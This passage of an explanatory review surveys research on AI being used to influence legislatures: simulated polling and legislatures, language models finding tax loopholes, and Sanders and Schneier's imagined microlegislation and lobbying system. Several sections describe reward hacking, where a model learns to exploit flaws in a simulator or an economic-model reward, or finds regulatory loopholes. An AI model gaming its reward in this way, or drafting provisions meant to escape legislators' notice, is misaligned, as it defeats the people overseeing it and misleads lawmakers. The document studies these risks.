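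An attacker might also want to know what constituents think. In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) had GPT-3.5 answer seven policy questions as 80 kinds of American, defined by ideology, age, gender and race. They collected 100 answers to each question from each kind, or 56,000 in total, for about $18. They estimated that surveying people on that scale would cost at least 1,000 times as much.

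The simulated answers matched a large 2022 survey well on differences between liberals and conservatives, with correlations typically above 0.85, but did much worse on differences by age, race and gender. The model also predicted opinion poorly on US involvement in the war in Ukraine, which began after its training data ended, because it applied familiar ideological divisions too broadly. It therefore failed a small test of transfer to a new issue. Cheap polling would be most valuable on new issues, because there are few real polls to consult.

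### Simulated legislatures

Researchers have started to build the kind of simulator that reinforcement learning would need. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) describes language-model agents that debate as members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, with experts scoring how believable the agents are. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents propose rules and vote on them over five rounds, and an agent earns ten points when its proposal wins. *Law in Silico* (2025) includes courts and a legislative module that revises the law in response to the agents' lawsuits.

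These systems show that language models can run something resembling a legislative process, but not whether real legislators would behave the same way. A simulated debate can be believable and still end in a different vote from the one real legislators would reach, and in NomicLaw the game's designers, rather than voters or party leaders, decide what earns points.

Comparisons with real politics have found faults in political simulations. *Digital Pantheon* (2026), a study of simulated coalition talks, reports that on a benchmark built from 2,225 European Parliament records, models without special steering lean towards the positions of dominant parties. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested agents built from the records of people who had taken part in a real deliberative poll, in which participants give their opinions before and after discussing an issue. The agents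 failed to reproduce the participants' initial opinions and gave too little weight to arguments attributed to their peers.

Faults in the simulation can lead to reward hacking. If simulated members defer too readily to the largest party, the system will learn a strategy that relies on this deference and may not work in a real legislature.

### Searching for legal loopholes

The strongest evidence that AI can find hacks comes from work on the text of rules. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) had simulated taxpayers search a formal model of the law for profitable sequences of actions. The prototype found a loophole in their case study. The main difficulty was turning legal text into formal rules, which even large language models did not do well enough.

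Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, worked directly with legal text. For each of 36 known US tax strategies, they gave two language models the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of the 36 answers from OpenAI's o1-preview and 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5.

One of o1-preview's answers describes a tax scheme that appears to be new. Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched for an earlier description and found none. In the scheme, a taxpayer holds the largest share of a trust fund that has made two opposite bets. The fund sells the losing bet first, and most of the loss goes to the taxpayer. Other investors then put in more money, so most of the gain goes to them when the fund sells the winning bet later in the year. The taxpayer gets a large deduction and little taxable income.

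Models were worse at recognising bad strategies. When the researchers changed a step in each of 36 strategies so that the strategy could not work, three newer models still judged 12 to 20 of them viable. An automated search would therefore produce many false leads, and checking them requires lawyers who often charge more than $1,000 an hour.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied whether a model would exploit loopholes without being told to look for them. They built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with the later amendments removed. The model read the rules and the scoring system, proposed strategies, and received rewards for high scores. Whenever it exploited a loophole, the researchers added a rule to close it and continued the training. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments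 had closed.

Training explains only part of the result, since sampling many answers from the untrained model found 54% of the real loopholes. Those loopholes are public, so the model's pretraining data may have described some of them. Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because the untrained model also found about 61% of the loopholes planted in invented worlds. Liu and colleagues treat their results only as evidence of a mechanism, because the simulator and an AI judge stand in for real institutions.

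This is close to the accidental hacking that worried Schneier most, but it does not test whether an AI could get a loophole enacted. A tax lawyer can check a proposed loophole against the statute, but checking a plan for moving a bill through committee requires knowing how the members would respond.

### How the forecasts have held up

In his 2021 Belfer Center essay, Schneier predicted that AI hacking of legislatures was "a long time" off, partly because an AI would first have to model people. He already looks too cautious about the modeling, because language models can imitate legislators well enough to predict most of their votes. However, much of that accuracy comes from party affiliation, and the models are still poor at imitating how people change their minds.

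Schneier's prediction about tax was closer. He thought the world would probably learn within a decade how many unknown loopholes an AI could find. The first apparently new strategy came within about four years, but he had hundreds or thousands in mind.

He also planned for specialised AI, because he thought practical uses of general AI were probably decades away. Most of the newer studies instead use general-purpose language models, which weakens the paper's argument about data, at least for predicting votes. Li, Gong and Jiang needed 20 past votes per member, and Kreutner and colleagues needed none. Sanders and Schneier had mentioned learning from few or no examples as a possible way to need less data, and it turned out to matter more than the curated datasets they put first.

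The models available in late 2026 are much more capable than the ones in nearly all of these experiments, so the scores for reading bills, drafting letters and finding loopholes probably understate what AI can now do. But none of the experiments shows an AI changing what a real legislature did, or discovering a new procedural trick that worked in one. Greater capability also does not give a model access to private conversations between members, or evidence of what would have happened without a particular meeting.

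Sanders and Schneier also forecast that a point of no return, after which governments could do little to forestall AI hacking, might come "within just a few decades". They based this on expert surveys about AI in general rather than on anything specific to legislatures. It is too early to say whether they were right. AI has advanced quickly enough since 2021 that a few decades seems too long an estimate, but only if hacking is limited by what the models can do. If access to legislators and knowledge of what influences them matter more, better models will bring the point of no return forward by less.

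Direct evidence would require an experiment in which researchers state a political goal in advance, let an AI choose a lawful strategy that nobody had suggested to it, use the strategy in randomly chosen legislatures, and compare the results with those in other legislatures. A university ethics board would probably reject this experiment, so researchers may have to rely on evidence from real lobbying campaigns.

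## How did the idea lead to the authors' work on AI lobbying, and how was it received?

Lobbying was only one of the uses Sanders and Schneier imagined for their models in 2021. In the first version of the paper, lobbyists are nodes in a graph, and one of the outcomes to predict is whether a policy document will include a particular provision. The word "microlegislation" does not appear there, and the language models are used to read documents rather than write them. By March 2023, AI-written microlegislation had become the authors' main example of how someone might hack a legislature.

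### Adding a writer to the graph

ChatGPT supplied the text generation that the idea had lacked. In *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, a January 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Sanders and Schneier pointed out that a chatbot could write letters to newspapers, comments on proposed regulations and millions of social media posts a day. They said the Federal Communications Commission had already received a million or more machine-drafted comments on net neutrality, and platforms had since become better at removing coordinated fakes. They were more worried about a chatbot paired with a model that could work out whom to write to.

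That model is the political network from the 2021 paper. It might find members of Congress who have influence with party leaders but such a low public profile that few lobbyists compete for their attention. It could then identify the outside group with the most effect on such a member's positions, and perhaps estimate how large a donation would influence that group. The chatbot would write a message suited to each audience. Sanders and Schneier thought that neither the model nor the chatbot would be enough alone.

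They were also more confident about data in the essay, where they listed the wide availability of training data as one reason to expect attacks on legislatures. In the paper, they had named the lack of labelled data as the first obstacle. Both statements are partly right. Votes and bills are public, but there is no public record of which message or donation changed a member's mind, and a chatbot doesn't provide that information.

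### Microlegislation

Two months later, the authors described a more complete system in *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, an essay for *MIT Technology Review*. They borrowed the term "microlegislation" from the political scientist Amy McKay, who uses it for small pieces of proposed law that serve narrow interests, sometimes in ways that are hard to see. To show how a law can hide its beneficiary, they cited a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of data about school students. The bill appealed to privacy advocates, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

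Microlegislation fits the definition of a hack better than most of the tasks in the 2021 paper, because a hidden provision works only if legislators don't notice it, and they are supposed to know roughly what they are voting for.

The imagined system has a proposal writer, an impact assessor and a lobbying strategist. The proposal writer is a language model trained further on past amendments and the bills they changed. It drafts small edits to a bill and estimates whether a human reader would notice what each one does. Language models can already summarise long documents, so it could make this estimate by checking whether a summary of the amended bill mentions the effect. A legislator's staff could run the same check before the vote, which would remove much of the lobbyist's advantage.

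The impact assessor estimates how much money each edit would make for the client. Sanders and Schneier consider this harder because the system has to turn legal text into quantities that an economic model can use. The estimate could also serve as the reward for training the proposal writer. That would risk the reward hacking that Schneier warned about in 2021, since the proposal writer might learn to exploit mistakes in the economic model instead of finding profitable amendments.

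The lobbying strategist is the 2021 graph model applied to lobbying. It represents messages and campaign contributions as passing along the graph's edges, and could be used to calculate the chance that a contribution of a given size will flip a legislator's vote on an amendment. This is a question about cause and effect, and causes are difficult to learn from past records.

Together, the parts would generate millions or even billions of possible amendments, keep the few likely to be most profitable, and plan how to get them passed. People would still have to meet the legislators and supply the money, so the authors expected AI to help mainly those who already had wealth and influence. They thought the biggest change would be in scale, especially in state and local politics, where winning a seat costs tens of thousands of dollars instead of millions and a single donor can matter a lot.

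### What McKay's study can support

The essay relies on McKay's research for evidence that this kind of lobbying works and that a computer can model it. In *Buying Amendments*, McKay (2019) linked interest groups' written requests to legislation that the Senate Finance Committee considered during the 2009 health reform. Sanders and Schneier give the numbers as 866 lobbying groups and 564 amendments. McKay later expanded the research into a book, *Stealth Lobbying*. According to the University of Exeter's press release *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, she used plagiarism-detection software, among other methods, to find senators' amendments that matched what the groups had asked for.

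McKay estimated that a group's chance of getting an amendment it requested was 7% without campaign contributions and 26% with them. Groups that gave to committee members had about 41% of their preferences met in the chairman's draft of the bill, compared with 22% for groups that didn't. The link between money and results was stronger for amendments than for votes and floor debates, which the public can follow more easily.

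McKay argues that contributions are more likely to bring success when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention. This nearly describes microlegislation, so Sanders and Schneier have good reason to look for weaknesses in committee amendments.

McKay's study gives less support to Sanders and Schneier's claim that it showed computer models can predict the likely fate of an amendment. A statistical model can fit the records of one committee and one reform without being able to forecast what another committee will do with another bill, which is what an attacker needs. Even with a contribution, an amendment's predicted chance of failure was 74%.

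Sanders and Schneier also write that contributions increased the amendments' chances of passing. But the rise from 7% to 26% seems to be in the chance that a senator offered the amendment in committee, a much earlier step. According to the University of Exeter, most of the apparently innocuous phrases that came with special-interest money never reached the bill.

The results also don't show how much of the increase the money caused. McKay compared donors with groups that lobbied the same people at the same time without contributing, which is better than comparing donors with everyone else. But a group that already has an ally on the committee may be both more willing to donate and more likely to get its amendment.

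Because of this uncertainty, an automated lobbyist could misjudge the value of a donation. Suppose an amendment is worth $10 million to a company, and one in ten amendments offered in committee becomes law. If the donation causes the whole 19-point increase, it adds 0.19 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $190,000, to the company's expected profit. If an existing friendship accounts for half of the increase, the donation adds only $95,000. An automated lobbyist trained on past donations and amendments could not tell which figure was right.

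Michael Munger, who reviewed McKay's book for the Independent Institute, finds the evidence of influence persuasive but argues that lobbying money has little net effect on policy overall. He compares lobbying to a tug of war, in which each side responds to the other's effort and the rope hardly moves. If he is right, giving AI to every lobbyist might change little. The argument is weaker for microlegislation, because opponents can't respond to a provision they haven't noticed. But a committee that suddenly received thousands of small amendments would probably start reading them more carefully, so a lobbyist who used the system at full scale could lose the obscurity that microlegislation depends on.

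### From technical safeguards to ordinary reforms

In the paper, Sanders and Schneier begin their discussion of safeguards by noting that many proposals for controlling AI rely on governments, which an AI hacker would attack. If an attacker could automatically disrupt any law against AI hacking, the practice might become "fundamentally ungovernable."

They consider several safeguards and find a cost in most of them:

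- Checks and balances limit the damage from an attack on any one institution, but they also give the attacker more places to attack.
- Transparency lets voters see and object to a corrupted decision, unless the attacker can manipulate public opinion as well.
- A tool for detecting manipulated policies could help, much as similar tools spot deepfakes, but a sufficiently advanced AI might fool it.
- A defensive AI could simulate attacks on different arrangements of a political system and pick the least vulnerable. The defenders would need access to the attacker's algorithm, or to one with a similar structure.

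The defensive AI would presumably also need a realistic model of the legislature, so the shortage of data would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

Sanders and Schneier add that fear of AI hacking could itself do harm. People who suspect a machine of dictating policy may resist any change and make lawmaking harder. This might stop some attacks, but it would favour conservative ways of governing over progressive reform.

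In their February 2023 article for the Belfer Center, the authors took this worry further and warned against "privileging the status quo." They rejected stricter identity checks, aggressive detection of AI-written messages and longer legislative procedures as answers, because none of these makes powerful people less powerful. They considered detectors unreliable and feared that a crackdown would exclude constituents who use AI to express or translate their own opinions. They also did not want governments to publish fewer records to deprive AI of training data.

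They turned instead to reforms that people had proposed long before ChatGPT. These included limits on campaign contributions, fuller disclosure of who pays for lobbying, and heavier penalties for organisations that benefit when AI impersonates constituents. Their most important recommendation was to make it easier for people to take part in politics, for example through paid leave to testify before a legislature and childcare at public meetings.

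In the *MIT Technology Review* essay, Sanders and Schneier added a proposal for narrower bills, which would make microlegislation harder to hide. Congress often packs many subjects into an omnibus bill thousands of pages long, which it has to pass by a deadline. Members can hardly reject a federal budget over one odd paragraph, so these bills are a good place to hide such provisions. Sanders and Schneier also wanted lobbyists to publish a short summary of their requests and reasons within days of a meeting. At the time, North Dakota required lobbying reports only once a year, often too late to affect the decision.

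Sanders and Schneier also asked for more time between amendments and votes, which is in some tension with their warning a month earlier about longer procedures. A short pause for public review is easier to defend than a general slowdown, but it helps only if someone reads the amendments, and it also gives lobbyists more time.

These reforms seem more practical than the paper's defensive AI because they work whether a person or a machine devised the strategy. But they do not solve the circular problem that legislators who benefit from the present rules would have to change them. The authors suggest only acting before AI hackers become more capable.

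Schneier (2023), in *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, was more hopeful about defensive AI, writing that the same systems that find loopholes could also close them. However, he expected the best loophole-finders to work for financial corporations rather than for the public. Loopholes must also be fixed after they are found, and he notes on his blog (*Entries Tagged "LLM"*) that software vendors can patch a flaw in days, but a country generally takes years to amend its tax code.

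### AI on the legislators' side

By 2025, the authors were writing more about what AI could do for legislators. In *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) predict that members of Congress will use AI to draft more detailed statutes, which would leave the executive branch less discretion. They cite a study of laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, in which significant legislation was 65% more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overturn the Chevron doctrine, which had given federal agencies broad power to fill in the details of laws, adds to the pressure on Congress to write those details itself.

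Sanders and Schneier now present lobbyists partly as people whom AI might replace. State legislatures with few resources borrow the most text from other states and from lobbyists' model bills. A cheap drafting tool could make them less dependent on outside help, but it could also shift influence to whoever builds the tool. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that technology companies could manipulate AI-written law, but they consider the risks "not dramatically different from what we endure today," a much calmer assessment than "fundamentally ungovernable."

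They give real examples. In 2023 a Brazilian municipality passed a law that ChatGPT had written, and the legislators who voted on it did not know. Ohio has used an AI tool to revise its administrative law since 2020. In 2024 the US House clerk's office began using AI to speed up cost estimates and compare bills with existing law.

These cases support the prediction that AI would help write laws. The Brazilian case comes closest to microlegislation because the legislators missed something about the text, though they missed who wrote it rather than a hidden benefit for somebody. No lobbyist in these cases uses AI to choose targets or plan a campaign, so they offer no evidence about the strategist, the part that came from the 2021 paper. The authors' examples of automated public comments, on net neutrality and Medicaid, both predate the paper. They show that one person can send a great many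 messages, the part of the threat that doesn't require a model of a political network.

The authors discussed the helpful and harmful uses together in their 2025 MIT Press book, *Rewiring Democracy*. According to the review *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), in one chapter they imagine AI advising lobbyists on where to send donations, and each legislator having an AI assistant that negotiates with many colleagues at once. They end the chapter by warning that AI will tend to concentrate influence among a powerful elite unless democracies prevent it.

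Sanders called AI a "power amplifying technology" in the Democracy Works podcast interview *How AI is changing democracy* (2026). He described a newly elected member of Japan's national legislature whose chatbot interviews voters about his party's platform and turns the conversations into proposed edits. The politician decides which edits to accept, and the voters can see whether their suggestions changed the text. The chatbot proposes small changes to a political document, much like the proposal writer from 2023, but here everybody can see the changes.

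### Responses to the paper and the essays

The paper seems to have attracted little discussion. Sanders and colleagues cite it in their own work on AI polling to support the statement that language models could help people "hack political systems." No one else appears to have published a sustained critique of its graph and sequence models. In January 2023, Nay described the worry that AI might first influence public policy through lobbying as a "novel concern," although Sanders and Schneier had published a similar one 15 months earlier.

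The general idea has spread further. *A+AI* (2024), a survey of threats from AI and algorithms, lists the hacking of social, economic and political systems as already happening. But its example is criminals breaking into computers, which is not what the 2021 paper is about.

The *New York Times* essay got a quicker response. According to seungoh's blog post *reverse turing test with chatgpt*, a reader named Gary Apple gave the essay's text to ChatGPT, asked for a rebuttal and sent the result to the newspaper, which printed it. The letter called Sanders and Schneier's fears "grossly exaggerated." The blogger then asked ChatGPT to rebut part of the letter, and it produced a more nuanced position.

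Sanders and Schneier began their Belfer Center article with this letter, presenting it as a case of an AI opposing the regulation of its own technology. That makes the AI sound more independent than it was, because a person chose the target, asked for the argument and submitted it. The letter better supports their later point in the article that these systems are tools directed by people. It also shows how little effort it takes to get a machine-written opinion into a newspaper, but not whether the opinion persuades anyone.

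Press coverage of the microlegislation essay was fairly cautious. The Washington Times (2023) described the threat as largely theoretical and noted that the authors had not seen lobbying firms use the technology. Schneier told the newspaper that he expected lobbyists to try it first on tax and regulatory legislation, where the financial gains are large. The article also listed improved detection among the authors' proposals, but they had actually objected that by the time an AI spotted unusual lobbying expenditure, the damage might already be done.

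Moshe Yudkowsky, a reader of Schneier's blog, raised a more basic objection in response to *Defending against AI Lobbyists*, the blog's copy of the Belfer Center article. He suggested that AI would let private citizens target legislators as effectively as lobbying groups do, and asked whether that would really be bad. Another reader, Clive Robinson, replied that AI might provide a lobbyist's eloquence but not the power and resources behind it.

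The authors had anticipated both positions. In the *New York Times* essay, they hoped AI might give "lobbying power to the powerless," but thought large institutions would probably benefit most because they have insiders and money. This seems right for a campaign across many states, but less clearly so for a small group that already has access to its local representative and lacks only the expertise to draft an amendment. A cheap AI lobbyist could matter more to that group than to a company that already employs several human lobbyists.

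### Reviews of the book

Reviewers of *Rewiring Democracy* objected mostly to its description of democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions. In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review for *Nature*, Eubanks (2025) argues that people form their preferences partly through politics itself, and that better information will not settle conflicts between truly incompatible interests.

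Her criticism applies only partly to the 2021 paper, where communication between people produces the political outcome. But it points to a weakness in the later voting simulations, which can predict votes well from party affiliation while making little use of the debate.

Diab, in a 2026 review also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, doubts that AI will be as useful in lawmaking as the authors expect. Legislators often reach a compromise by leaving a key provision vague and letting the courts interpret it later. An AI reviewer that looks for inconsistent wording, as Sanders and Schneier propose, could flag the ambiguity that made agreement possible. Deliberate vagueness could also help a microlegislator, since it makes a provision that benefits one company easier to hide.

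*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* criticises the book for cataloguing AI products without evaluating how well they work, and finds its remedies weak, arguing for example that a call for transparency means little if even a system's engineers can't explain its output. This is a fair complaint about AI models, but less so about the disclosure rules from 2023, because a lobbyist can report a meeting and the amendment it was about without knowing how the software came up with either.
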